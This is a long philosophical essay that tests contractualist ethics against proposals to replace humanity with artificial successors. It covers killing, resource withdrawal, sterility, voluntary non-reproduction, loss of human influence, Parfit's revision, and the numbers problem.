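In *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Sydney Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems should approximate the agreements rational parties would form, using shortcuts when working out the full agreement would take too much effort. A system could do this without having standing, and perhaps without owing us anything, since the duty to build it that way might be one its makers owe us. How well it would protect us depends on which agreement it approximates. If it approximated a bargain for mutual advantage, it would protect us less as we became weaker, whereas Scanlon's test would require it to consider our complaints even if we had nothing to bargain with.

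## What living people could object to in each form of replacement

If successors we never make and humans who are never born have no complaints, then the only people who can object to a principle about replacement are those alive now and those who will exist whatever we choose, such as a child due next month. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a view that fits this restriction. It holds that human extinction, other things being equal, makes things neither better nor worse, and that what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist.

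Other things are unlikely to be equal when a species dies out, so we need to look at how each form of replacement would affect the people on the list.

### Four reasons against extinction

In a 2017 article, Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why human extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two reasons.

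People who never exist have no standing, so the unborn millions can't be grounds for an objection. The loss of civilisation can't be grounds for one as an impersonal loss, but it may also be a personal loss. For example, a physicist might object that her own work will come to nothing, but not that the universe will contain no more physics. In her earlier thesis, Finneron-Burns wrote that extinction might be bad but couldn't be an injustice, since there is nobody to whom it would be unjust.

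On this account, an extinction wrongs nobody if it causes no living person pain, distress or early death. Very few extinctions would meet this condition, and the clearest example is one in which everyone freely decides not to have children and then lives out a contented life. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that the account also makes other extinctions less wrong in one respect than many people have thought, because it doesn't count the absence of future lives against them.

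Scanlon lets people object to how a principle treats them, as well as to harms such as pain, death and trauma. Their complaints against replacement can therefore include losing control over their bodies or having to depend on someone else's goodwill.

### Killing

Someone who would die under the first principle can object that she would lose the rest of her life. She can object even if the killing is painless and everyone dies on the same night, with no warning and no one left to grieve. She has reason now to want the years she would lose, and the test doesn't require anyone to survive to protest.

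Her complaint has no serious rival among the living. Somebody who longs to see better beings take over would be disappointed if we forbade the killing, but disappointment is much less bad than death. (An artificial mind that already exists and will die without our electricity would be a more serious rival.)

It wouldn't help a defender of replacement to say that she doesn't intend anyone's death, only wants the land, and would be glad if the inhabitants somehow survived without it. Scanlon explains why in *Intention and Permissibility*, by Scanlon and Dancy. Killing one person to save five others with his organs is clearly impermissible. Many philosophers think this is because the killer would intend the death, but Scanlon thinks it is because saving the five doesn't justify an exception to the prohibition on killing, whatever the killer intends.

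In the transplant case, five living patients will die without one person's organs. If saving them doesn't justify killing that person, it is hard to see how creating successors could justify killing anyone, since the successors lose nothing if we don't create them. Living people can therefore reasonably reject a principle that permits killing them to create successors.

### Withdrawal of resources

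Suppose Omar owns the farmland that feeds a village. He makes a million pounds a year from it, and a company that runs artificial minds offers him five million a year for the same land. If he accepts, the villagers will starve. Omar could object to a principle that forbids the deal because he would lose the extra four million pounds a year. But if the principle permits the deal, a villager could object that she will die, which is far worse for her than the lost income is for him.

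Omar may say that he isn't killing anyone and has merely stopped providing food. But Scanlon's remark about transplants also covers a doctor who withholds treatment from one patient so that his organs can go to five others. Scanlon says the benefit to the five doesn't justify an exception to the requirement to give aid, either. Omar has even less excuse than the doctor, because he gains money and saves nobody.

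The result changes if Omar uses part of his extra income to feed and house the villagers better than before. They may still miss farming and dislike depending on him, but these complaints are weaker, and arrangements such as a secure share of the rent could answer them. So people can reject the principle as it stands, because it permits withdrawal even if they die or fall into poverty. A narrower principle that guaranteed them enough to live well would be much harder to reject.

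The villagers might starve even if there were no one like Omar. If a thousand farmers each sold one field, the sales together could cause starvation, though no single sale would leave anybody hungry. The villagers can still object to the combined effect of letting everyone sell, as in the case of the thousands of polluters.

### Imposed sterility

Living people could object to being sterilised by a virus, even though it wouldn't shorten their lives and might cause no pain. Many people want children more than almost anything else, and those who don't can change their minds. Everyone also has reason to want control over what others do to their bodies. A woman who never wanted children and never finds out about the virus can share that complaint, because it rests on reasons anyone in her position would have, whatever her own plans.

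Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, thinks that the wish to leave successors behind can be a central and virtuous part of an ethical life, but that it should sometimes give way, especially when we expect serious harm or distress. A couple may have to give up their plans to have children if any child of theirs would live in agony. The case for replacement gives prospective parents no such reason. It rests on the claim that artificial offspring would live even better than their children, who could still have good lives.

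Someone might offer the couple an artificial child as compensation. Some couples would be glad to have one, and Moravec would tell them it was theirs in every way that mattered. But they could have accepted one without being sterilised. If they refuse, they have still lost the child they wanted and been offered something they didn't ask for in its place.

The living people on the other side are those who would like to see humanity end soon, and perhaps those who would enjoy more space in the meantime. Neither group has nearly as much at stake as the couple, so people can reasonably reject the principle.

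### Voluntary non-reproduction

Shiller's own proposal is harder to reject, because it leaves everyone free to have children. The people with the best reason to object are those who want humanity to continue and must watch it die out because other people don't want children.

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, describes in detail what living people might lose. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die. He asks how you would react if you knew that you would live to a normal age but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Few of us would be indifferent, even though we wouldn't be there to see it, and much of what we do would probably come to seem less worthwhile. Someone looking for a cure for cancer might give up, since the cure could be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help people only briefly.

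The asteroid also kills everyone you love, which makes it hard to tell how much humanity's survival matters to you apart from theirs. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no one has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, yet most people sink into apathy, and even sex loses much of its appeal. Scheffler's *afterlife conjecture* is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

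If Scheffler is right, people who care about humanity's survival have a complaint that passes the individualist restriction. A cancer researcher can say that a principle permitting extinction would take away the point of her life's work, without having to claim that a universe without humans is worse. Greaves, reviewing Scheffler's 2018 book on future generations, reports that he calls such reasons *reasons of interest* and also recognises reasons of love, valuation and reciprocity.

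The researcher's complaint is about the lost value of her work as well as her distress. A government could relieve the distress by giving everyone a drug that made them believe humanity would continue, but Scheffler thinks we would expect the drug only to make us mistaken about the value of our activities, not to restore it. So the complaint goes further than the psychological trauma on Finneron-Burns's list, and hiding the coming extinction from the researcher wouldn't remove it.

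It is less clear how strong the complaint is. Scheffler relies on a novel and on his own sense of how people would react, and he admits these reactions are speculative. He also thinks some things would still matter in an infertile world, including relief from severe pain and probably friendship, so people might still have a good deal to live for.

Successors would also save some projects. A mathematician could hope that artificial minds would build on her theorems, and a novelist might still have readers. The cancer researcher's work wouldn't help successors without cells, because they couldn't get cancer. In a footnote, Scheffler considers a new species of nonhuman persons who appear just as humans die out. He thinks they might console us somewhat, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. But he doubts that they would seem as good to us as the survival of our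 own species, partly because they might not give us what he calls "a personalized relation to the future". Someone whose friends and community outlive her can imagine a place for herself among them, but she might find it harder to imagine one among strangers of another kind.

To protect the researcher's work, though, we might have to make somebody have children. Suppose Lena doesn't want any. A principle that required her to have a child would impose pregnancy, birth and perhaps many years of care on her, and it is hard to see how it could pass Scanlon's test. Lena would lose control of her body, while the researcher would still have her friends and her freedom even if her work lost much of its point.

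The researcher has a better case for milder measures. She could ask for free childcare and cheap housing for families, which would cost other people only some tax. If most people stay childless because they lack these things, she can object to a principle that lets society withhold them.

#### The last generation

Extinction without killing could still be hard on the last people alive. According to Scheffler, the youngest would have nobody to look after them in old age and no working economy. Knowing this, they might be less willing to support their elders, who might in turn do less for theirs, until everyone was worse off. Scheffler doubts that this fully explains our horror at extinction. He thinks we would still regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe even if the last generation had robots to care for them.

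Artificial successors weaken the complaint more than they lessen the horror. If they can grow food and nurse people, the last generation needn't be hungry or neglected. The young can insist that somebody arrange this in advance, but once that is done, they can't cite the danger of neglect as a reason to make Lena have a child.

Being the last may be sad even for people with every comfort. But humanity won't survive forever, so some generation must be the last. Lenman argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. A contractualist can't dismiss the sadness of today's young people for that reason, since they would feel it themselves. But if we put off extinction for a thousand years, other people will face it then, with just as much to be sad about, so the sadness of being last doesn't by itself favour a principle that keeps humanity going.

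Under voluntary extinction, young people also keep the option of having children, which sterilisation would take away. A girl who is five when everybody else stops having children can have a child twenty years later if she can find a willing partner or a sperm bank. Voluntary extinction happens only if people her age also decide against having children.

Nobody can reasonably reject voluntary non-reproduction as long as having children is a real option and somebody provides for the last people alive. This permits only a narrow range of cases, but they include the kind of extinction Shiller says he wants.

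### Gradual loss of share and influence

People may become richer while their share of the world's wealth falls. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold and the human share drops from all of it to one per cent, so that humans have ten times as much as before. Someone might resent that humans no longer own the other ninety-nine per cent, but it would be hard for her to insist that everybody give up a tenfold gain so that humans can own a larger fraction of a much smaller economy.

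Losing any real say is more serious. A pensioner who can't vote out or sue the people who pay her, or support herself without them, depends on their goodwill alone. She may be comfortable for the rest of her life, but she can't do much if they stop paying. She can object without showing that they will stop, because she has reason to want some control over whether she eats.

People who want to hand over more work to machines can object to a total ban because it would deprive them of wealth, leisure and perhaps better medicine. They have less reason to object to a principle that permits the handover only while humans keep reliable means of protecting what they need. Such a principle might slow the handover and make some products more expensive, but it would protect these people too and leave them with most of the benefits.

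So people can reject the fifth principle as stated, because it allows humans to end up with no real say. As with the thousand farmers, this objection holds even though no single robot purchase transfers much power. But people can't reject every principle that lets their share of resources or their influence decline.

The forum post *Why I am not a successionist* suggests a different condition. It accepts very gradual human improvement if each generation grows out of the one before and has its endorsement, and if nobody gets "replaced" at any particular moment. The post likens this to our evolution from earlier apes. It contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

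If each generation endorsed the change, that would be good evidence that it wasn't a burden, but only if that generation could have refused it. People who grew up relying on machines for food, news and advice might endorse the next step because they couldn't imagine managing without the machines. A contractualist should ask what reasons they had to refuse, and whether refusing would have left them worse off.

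With only living people and those sure to exist as claimants, the five principles fare as follows.

| Form of replacement | Strongest complaint against permitting it | Strongest rival complaint | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | Losing the rest of one's life | Disappointment at not seeing better beings take over | Rejected |
| Withdrawal of resources | Starvation or poverty | Lost income for whoever controls the resources | Rejected, unless people keep enough to live well |
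| Imposed sterility | Losing the chance to have children, and control over one's body | Disappointment that humanity continues | Rejected |
| Voluntary non-reproduction | Losing the point of projects that need a human future | Having to bear and raise an unwanted child | Permitted, if the choice is free and the last people have care |
| Gradual loss of share and influence | Having no means of protecting what one needs | Losing wealth, leisure and better medicine | Rejected as stated, but permitted if people keep reliable protection |

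### When living people disagree

The verdicts so far barely cover living people who badly want replacement or would benefit from it. Suppose Mara wants to create artificial children and thinks of them as humanity's heirs. Tomas has a fatal disease that only much more capable machines will be able to cure. Ruth wants nothing to do with any of this and would like to raise human children in a human world.

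Mara has a real complaint against a ban on artificial offspring, since it would prevent her from doing what she most wants to do. If her project burdens other people only slightly, this complaint may be enough to defeat the ban. (The artificial children would have complaints of their own if she treated them badly.) But Mara's complaint isn't enough to justify sterilising Ruth or taking the land Ruth lives on, because Ruth would lose far more than Mara would gain.

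Tomas has a much stronger complaint than Mara, because he will die without the machines. If Ruth's only objection is that humans will have less influence in a world with such machines, his complaint is stronger than hers. We should then let the machines be built, even if Ruth sincerely hates the result. (This assumes that the cure is certain to work and that the machines are safe, and neither is likely to be certain in practice.)

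But the cure Tomas needs doesn't require humanity to disappear. He can reject a principle that bans the research, but not one that allows it and forbids killing people or leaving them defenceless. If he could be cured only by killing Ruth, he would be in the same position as the patients who need a transplant.

### What a majority can settle

Suppose that ninety-nine people in a hundred agree to let a virus make them infertile, so that humanity will die out and better beings can succeed it. If they know what they are agreeing to and have a real alternative, they have little complaint about their own infertility. But their agreement does not weaken Ruth's complaint. In a world of eight billion people, the one per cent who did not agree would number eighty million.

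The majority don't need to infect Ruth to infect themselves. If they leave her alone, they lose the satisfaction of seeing humanity end, along with whatever land and energy she and her descendants use. None of them can claim that this loss is as bad for him as forced sterility is for her. So Ruth's refusal would be enough to make sterilising her wrong, even if no one else refused.

Under Scanlon's test, an objection counts only as much as the reason behind it, so this doesn't give Ruth a veto over everything she dislikes. She might also object to her neighbours' decision to have no children, because she wants her own children to grow up among other families. Her loss may be serious, but making her neighbours have children would burden them more. She also can't stop them from buying robots merely because the town will feel less human.

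Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. If a country lets an artificial system run its electricity grid, it can't keep the old operators just for Ruth. Suppose that both arrangements are safe and give everybody the power they need. Some people will be unhappy whichever the country chooses, and if any unhappy person could block a change, nobody could change anything. People have good reason to accept the result of a fair vote on such a choice, even if they lose.

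A majority vote can settle a choice only between options that nobody could reasonably reject. It can't make it acceptable to cut off Ruth's electricity altogether so that the system can support more artificial minds. She could reasonably reject that option before the vote, and losing the vote doesn't weaken her complaint.

Many of the people affected will be too young to vote. A child who is two when the adults hand over the grid may live with the result for eighty years, while many of those who voted for it will be dead within thirty. She has reason to object to any arrangement that her generation can't reverse, and the adults can meet much of that objection by keeping trained operators and a way to switch back.

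## Impersonal reasons to create better beings

A defender of replacement can admit that nobody has a complaint about never being created. Suppose the Earth could support either ten billion humans whose lives rate 60 on some scale of well-being or ten billion successors whose lives rate 90. The defender may think that the successors' world is better, whoever lives in it, and that this gives us enough reason to create it.

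Beard and Kaczmarek report that Parfit, in his last paper, tried to say what such a judgement could mean. According to his *Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, one outcome is better than another in one way if it benefits people more in total, and in another way if it benefits each person more. If we count a good life as a benefit to the person who lives it, the successors' world is better in both ways.

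Scanlon can accept all of this, since he thinks impersonal values are real. But under his impersonalist restriction, nobody can appeal to these values to reject a principle that protects living people.

### Why Scanlon leaves impersonal reasons out

Scanlon explains the exclusion of impersonal reasons in an essay in *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (Stepanians and Frauchiger 2021). His example is filling the Grand Canyon with trash. People who want to see the canyon unspoiled have a personal reason to object, but he thinks its grandeur also gives us a reason that doesn't depend on them. If we ignore that second reason, we are at fault, but we don't wrong the person who points it out.

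He distinguishes these faults with what he calls the *remorse test*, which holds that the way we ought to feel bad about an act indicates what kind of wrong it is. When he read Peter Singer's argument for giving to famine relief, he was troubled less by the badness of starvation than by the thought that starving people had reasons to want his help and he was ignoring them. We can apply the same test to replacement. If we sterilise Ruth, who wanted children, we should apologise to her. If we decide not to make Nova, the successor who would have had a wonderful life, we may be sorry that the world lacks her, but there is nobody to apologise to.

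Critics may say that Ruth's objection is redundant. She has a reason to object only because sterility is bad for her, so perhaps its badness alone explains the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar worry by comparing torture with a lightning strike that causes the same injuries. Contractualists explain why torture is morally much worse by saying that another agent has treated the victim in a way she could reasonably reject. A utilitarian can reply that the torturer also shows a gross failure of benevolence, so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

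The dispute is partly about why people matter. On one view, which Scanlon says Victor Tadros urged on him, what happens to human beings matters because they are valuable. Scanlon thinks human beings are special because they have reasons of their own, including reasons to want not to be treated in certain ways. If Ruth matters because she is valuable, we can ask whether a successor would be more valuable, whereas on Scanlon's view she matters because of reasons she would still have even if a better being could replace her.

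### Living by one's own values

Impersonal values can affect the test through the people who care about them. Mara's complaint against a ban on artificial children is personal, even though she is responding to an impersonal value. People who want humanity to continue can argue the same way. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler argues that humanity's survival matters more to us, in one sense, than our own, because humanity's imminent end would threaten our ability to care about other things more than our own imminent deaths would.

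The strength of Mara's complaint depends on how much she would lose, so it isn't enormous just because her project would do enormous good by creating trillions of wonderful lives. Suppose a sculptor wants to demolish your house to make room for a monument. If the town refuses, she loses the chance to build what she has lived for. That may be a serious loss, but it wouldn't be twice as serious if the monument would have been twice as beautiful.

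Mara may feel this misses the point, because she wants better beings to exist for the sake of the lives they would have, not so that she can live by her values. Scanlon would say this reason falls outside his test, which leaves open whether it could weigh against the test's result.

### Can a great good outweigh an obligation?

Scanlon doesn't rule out such a conflict. He is open to a moral pluralism on which acts can be wrong in different ways. If two kinds of moral reasoning conflict, he thinks neither can settle the matter, and we have to ask what we have most reason to do in a more general sense. Parfit describes a version of contractualism that keeps the impersonalist restriction but allows that acts wrong in Scanlon's sense might be justified if they would prevent things from going much worse. On this version, sterilising Ruth could wrong her and still be what we have most reason to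 do.

But Scanlon thinks obligation usually takes priority. In the 1998 book, he wrote that an act's wrongness seems to be a reason against it that is "at least normally, decisive against any competing considerations". Part of his explanation is that the test already makes room for much of what we value. We could reasonably reject a principle that told us to give every stranger's interests the same weight as our own in every choice, because we couldn't then favour our friends or carry out our plans. So when we conclude that an act is wrong, we have already taken our personal stake in other values into account.

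This doesn't help with purely impersonal values, which have not counted at all. For these, a contractualist has to rely on the reason we care about justifying ourselves to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral behaviour realises a relation of "mutual recognition", and we would give up that relation with Ruth if we sterilised her to make the world better. Someone who would kill people to make room for better lives also seems to misunderstand why those people matter, like the friend in Scanlon's example who would steal a stranger's kidney for you.

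None of this proves that impersonal value could never justify a serious wrong, but it is hard to think of a convincing case in which it does. Suppose we could keep trash out of the Grand Canyon only by killing a night watchman. Hardly anyone would think we should kill him, even if the canyon were ten times grander. We might well break a lunch date to save the canyon, but any sensible principle about promises would allow that, so we wouldn't be wronging anybody.

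A defender of replacement will say that trillions of lives are at stake, not scenery. We do find it easier to imagine overriding an obligation when lives are at stake, but we usually imagine a disaster in which people suffer or die, and those people have complaints of their own. If we don't make the successors, nobody suffers or dies as a result.

Handfield thinks our descendants may face a real conflict of this kind. He argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons to prolong it, but he expects impartial reasons eventually to favour hastening its end. Under Scanlon's test, the last generations could base complaints on their attachments, but nobody could base a complaint on the impartial reasons. Ending the species over the objections of people with enough at stake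 would therefore be wrong, though the impartial reasons could still be real.

### Parfit's case for letting impersonal reasons in

Parfit argued that Scanlon had defended the impersonalist restriction only by definition, and that a definition can't settle whether the badness of an outcome helps make an act blameworthy. The remorse test gives Scanlon a better defence, because it rests on a substantive claim about which kind of remorse fits which kind of fault.

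In Parfit's main example, a community chooses a selfish energy policy that is somewhat better for its members but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. Because of the non-identity problem, he thinks no future person could reject the policy on personal grounds. He concludes that people who do exist should be able to reject it because it makes things go much worse.

He thought this change would make little difference to most contractualist reasoning. He said I might reasonably reject a policy that puts a great burden on me to give very many people small benefits, even if it makes the outcome better. But he made one important exception, for acts that affect future people.

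Dropping the restriction also supports a more ambitious claim. In *On What Matters*, Parfit argued that the best versions of contractualism, Kantian ethics and rule consequentialism converge. Rule consequentialists tell us to follow *optimific* principles, those whose general acceptance would make things go best. The Kantian part of the argument rests on a formula that Setiya (2018) quotes in *Wrong-making Reasons*: "Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will." Parfit thinks we all have impartial reasons to want things to go best. He argues that these reasons are strong enough that everyone could rationally choose optimific principles, including the people those principles burden. He also argues that there are no other principles that everyone could rationally choose. If he is right, Kantians and rule consequentialists should follow the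 same principles.

To bring in contractualism, Parfit needs to show that nobody could reasonably reject these principles. He claims that when there is only one relevant principle that everyone could rationally choose, every alternative faces a stronger objection than anyone could have to that principle. An act is then wrong just when it is disallowed by a principle that is, in his words, "optimific, uniquely universally willable, and not reasonably rejectable".

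This claim seems false when a principle puts a great burden on one person so that many better-off people get small benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Sometimes the optimific principle protects the individual anyway, as many rule consequentialists think it does for Jones in the transmitter room. When it doesn't, other people can object to protecting that person because doing so fails to maximise everyone's well-being. They can make this objection only if we drop the impersonalist restriction.

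### How the revised theory could endorse replacement

One possible principle requires us to sterilise unwilling humans, just once, so that far better beings can succeed them. Without the restriction, someone could defend this principle as follows.

1. The successors' world would be much better than a human one, even after we allow for the distress of the last humans.
2. Everyone, including Ruth, therefore has an impartial reason to want the successors' world.
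3. Ruth objects that she would lose control over her body and the chance to have children. This complaint is as strong as it ever was.
4. Mara objects to any principle that lets us leave Ruth alone, because it would make things go far worse. Scanlon's theory didn't allow her to say this.
5. If Mara's objection is stronger than Ruth's, Ruth can't reasonably reject the principle that requires sterilisation, and Mara can reject the alternatives.
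6. It would then be wrong *not* to sterilise Ruth.

Someone who accepts the revision can still resist this argument. Without the words "just once", the principle would expose the successors to the same threat from even better beings, so it might not be optimific. Parfit thinks people have stronger claims the worse off they are, which favours Ruth over the successors. He also allows that a great burden can sometimes justify rejecting a principle that would make the outcome better. But none of this limits how much the goodness of an outcome can count. If a thousand wonderful lives aren't enough to defeat Ruth's objection, a defender of replacement can still ask whether a trillion would be.

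In his reply to Parfit, also in Stepanians and Frauchiger's volume, Scanlon says that even without this revision, contractualists have two ways to deal with cases like the selfish energy policy. The people who live with the policy's effects may have a complaint because of the position they are in, as Kumar argues. If they don't, contractualists can say that the policy is wrong in another way, because it makes things go much worse. This second explanation doesn't imply that the policy wrongs those people, but if they have no objection, it probably doesn't.

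Scanlon also considers a halfway position. Nobody can reject a principle for impersonal reasons, but these reasons can make it unreasonable for someone else to reject one. Suppose people walking over sand dunes will destroy a habitat for plants and birds, and walking elsewhere would be mildly inconvenient for them. Given the value of the dunes, this inconvenience might not be a good enough reason to reject a ban. But to show that walking on the dunes is wrong, we also have to show that someone can reject a principle permitting it, and no one has a personal reason to do so. Scanlon therefore still prefers to say that damaging the dunes is wrong in a different way.

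The halfway position would be a bigger threat to Ruth than to the walkers. A defender of replacement needs to show only that sterilising Ruth is permissible, not that leaving her alone is wrong. Sterilising her is permissible if the value of the successors' world makes her objection unreasonable. A contractualist can reply that forced sterility is far worse than a detour around the dunes, and that the extra value is irrelevant when somebody's body is at stake, just as the football is irrelevant when Jones is in agony. This seems right, but it relies on a direct judgement about which reasons are sufficient.

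Many contractualists will think that Parfit's revision gives up what attracted them to the theory. Scanlon said that how surprising we should find the conclusion of Parfit's Kantian argument depends partly on how close the theories Parfit discusses are to Kant's. Similarly, it isn't very surprising that contractualists agree with rule consequentialists once people may reject a principle for failing to produce the best outcome.

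### Whether happy lives give us a reason to create them

A contractualist could also deny that we have any reason to create successors merely because they would be happy. Johann Frick defends this view in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), where he argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He compares having children with making promises. If you promise to water a neighbour's plants, you have a reason to water them, but you don't have a reason to make promises just so that you can keep them.

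In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) find Frick's explanation of the Asymmetry between miserable and happy lives more plausible than earlier attempts. In their analysis, Frick relies on a conditional principle and two rules of inference. Roughly, the principle gives us a reason to ensure that *if* Nova exists, her life goes well. We can do this either by giving her a good life or by not creating her. If her life would be wretched whatever we did, we can satisfy the principle only by not creating her. If her life would be wonderful, we satisfy the principle whether or not we create her, so it gives us no reason to create her.

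On this view, we have no reason to create a trillion happy successors for their own sake, just as we have no reason to make promises in order to keep them. But Frick also wants to explain cases like Clare's, in which waiting two months would mean having a different and healthier child. If Clare is going to have a child anyway, she has a reason to have the one whose life would go better. That could help Shiller, because if there is going to be a next generation anyway, the same reasoning seems to favour making it one of happy successors rather than humans. So Frick gives a better answer to people who want to *add* happy successors than to people who want to have them *instead of* human children. But even if we have a reason to choose the happier child, it isn't a reason to sterilise people who would choose differently.

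The forum post *against conditional beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions. He contrasts "state-regarding" reasons with "bearer-regarding" ones. At first, state-regarding reasons are reasons to bring valuable things into existence, but according to the post, he later uses the term for something else. The objection matters because we can care about well-being for the sake of the people who have it and still think it good to create happy people. Chappell's utilitarian, for example, doesn't treat people as containers for well-being but could still see a reason to create Nova.

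Frick had earlier defended what John Broome calls the *intuition of neutrality*, on which adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse, other things being equal. One of his arguments, which he takes from Broome, is that when we decide how much to spend on saving lives through road safety, we ignore the well-being of all the survivors' future descendants, although it would probably be far greater than the survivors' own. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we also ignore descendants who will have bad lives, which neutrality doesn't require. They suspect that we ignore both groups because we know so little about them. When we do know something, as with genetic screening to prevent disabilities, we count the effects on future people. But Frick can explain the screening example, because he thinks we have reason to make people's lives go well if they are going to exist.

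Neutrality can also seem to justify too much. Broome's "greediness objection" is, roughly, that a neutral addition can cancel out something bad. If killing humans is bad and adding successors is neutral, doing both might be neither better nor worse than doing neither. Frick tries to answer this objection, but a contractualist can condemn the killing without his answer, because the victims' complaints don't depend on how we rank the outcomes.

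### Whether humanity's value favours humans

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that we have an impersonal reason to keep humanity going even if happy lives don't give us a reason to create them. He thinks humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that we respond appropriately to this value by trying to sustain humanity into the future. An orchestra recruits new violinists because it would otherwise come to an end, not because there should be as many violinists as possible. Similarly, we may have reason to want future humans without having a reason to add as many happy ones as we can.

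Beard and Kaczmarek say that Frick's view preserves the individualist restriction but undermines the impersonalist one. Scanlon could avoid that conflict by treating humanity's value the way he treats the Grand Canyon's. Humanity's value would then give us a reason to keep humanity going, but nobody could use it to reject a principle that lets Lena remain childless. So the impersonalist restriction excludes an argument for continuing humanity as well as an argument for creating its successors.

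In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen groups Frick with G. A. Cohen as thinking that humanity is an appropriate object of *conservative valuing*, which means caring about preserving valuable things that already exist. If you love an old oak, you won't cut it down just because you could plant a finer tree. This attitude favours humanity over successors we haven't made yet. But once successors had a long history of their own, people could value them in the same way.

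It also matters what we are trying to conserve. *‘Humanity’* observes that people often use the word as if it named something like a corporate entity, independent of its members, and that Frick leaves open what its survival would involve. If humanity is a biological species, no machine can carry it on. If it is more like an orchestra, with traditions that each generation learns from the last, successors who grew up among us might count as new members. In Frick's example, each human generation vanishes without trace before the next is born. This suggests that biology isn't enough for humanity to survive in the way we care about, but it doesn't show that humanity could survive without biology.

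Even if only humans can continue humanity, Frick's argument may not require many of them, just as a small orchestra is still an orchestra. Shiller was willing to keep a token human population if our species is worth preserving for its own sake, so he could accept everything Frick says about humanity's value and still give the rest of the planet to the successors.

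## Whether the numbers count when lives are at stake on both sides

Impersonal value may not justify replacement over a living person's objection, but saving other people's lives might. Once digital persons exist, they can die, and they may need the same land or power that humans need to survive. If so, each of them has as strong a complaint as any human, and they could far outnumber us. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time seems unable to say whether their greater number matters.

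### One against five

The philosopher John Taurek raised the problem in a 1977 article, *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagined six strangers who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth of it each. Most people think that whoever has the drug should save the five. Taurek saw no duty to do so and said he would toss a coin.

Scanlon's test, in its simplest form, seems to support his view. David can object to a principle that sends the drug to the five, since he would die, and each of the five can make the same objection to a principle that sends it to David. Compared pairwise, these objections are equally strong, because each concerns one person's death. None of the five can strengthen her complaint by mentioning the other four, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of a similar case, their deaths don't happen to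 her.

A coin toss gives everyone a 50% chance of living, and any other procedure gives somebody less, so it looks like the one principle nobody could reject. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, explains that Taurek favoured the coin because he thought we show people equal concern only by giving each an equal and positive chance. The size of the larger group makes no difference to this argument, and as Sanders describes Taurek's view, we should toss the coin even for one person against ten billion.

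Taurek also argued that if David owned the drug, he wouldn't have to give it away and die, and that a stranger who owned it could have no duty that David lacked. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, applied this assumption to another case. Most of us think you needn't relieve a stranger's agony if it means putting up with minor pain yourself. On Taurek's assumption, I needn't relieve the stranger's agony either, even if my only alternative is to relieve your minor pain and I would lose nothing by doing either. That is hard to believe, so David seems to have a permission to save himself that a rescuer with nothing to lose doesn't share.

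Some contractualists accept the coin toss. Suikkanen thinks it is so clearly wrong that requiring it would discredit contractualism. In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) took the coin toss as a reason to give up the individualist restriction.

### Breaking the tie

Frances Kamm devised an argument for saving the greater number without adding claims together, and Scanlon adapted it in his 1998 book. In Suikkanen's version, A is alone in one sinking boat, B and C are in another, and a rescuer can reach only one boat in time.

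1. Suppose first that C isn't there. A and B have equal claims, so the rescuer may save either.
2. Now put C in B's boat. If a principle still lets the rescuer save either boat, C's presence makes no difference to what she must do or how she must decide.
3. C can object that such a principle doesn't give saving her life the significance it gives to saving A's or B's.
4. So the principle must let C's presence make a difference. The claims of A and B already balance, and C's claim breaks the tie.
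5. The rescuer must therefore go to C, and since B is in the same boat, she saves B as well.

Otsuka objects that this argument tacitly relies on adding claims together. C's claim by itself only equals A's, just as B's does. C's claim can be decisive only because B's claim already matches A's, so the case for going to their boat depends on B's and C's claims taken together. That looks like the complaint of a group, which the individualist restriction excludes.

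Suikkanen, following Iwao Hirose, Kamm and Rahul Kumar, replies that matching claims is different from adding them. The claims of A and B neutralise each other and leave only C's, so nobody is adding B's claim to C's to outweigh A's. B is merely lucky to be with C, since A could just as well have been in C's boat. (According to Scanlon, Kamm prefers to say that the claims "balance", because a neutralised claim is still a claim.) Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, suggests that part of the disagreement comes from different conceptions of pairwise comparison.

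The reply shows how numbers could matter without anyone calculating a total. It doesn't fully answer Otsuka, though. C would have no case against A if B were safe on shore, and the reply doesn't explain why C can disregard A's death once B has a matching claim.

Zhang also argues that step 3 doesn't show that the rescuer must simply save the larger group, because a weighted lottery that gave B and C a two-thirds chance would let C's presence make a difference too. Zhang adds that many people feel each member's claim gets stronger as the group grows, but the tie-breaking argument gives each member the same claim whether the group has two members or a billion. And if several people's lesser injuries can tie with one person's death, Zhang asks what prevents a large number of headaches from doing the same.

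### Scanlon's second attempt

Scanlon now accepts Otsuka's objection. C's complaint that her presence changes nothing is an objection to strict pairwise comparison, which Scanlon has since given up, rather than a further personal reason to reject a principle. His new argument is based on what other people would lose if someone rejected a principle.

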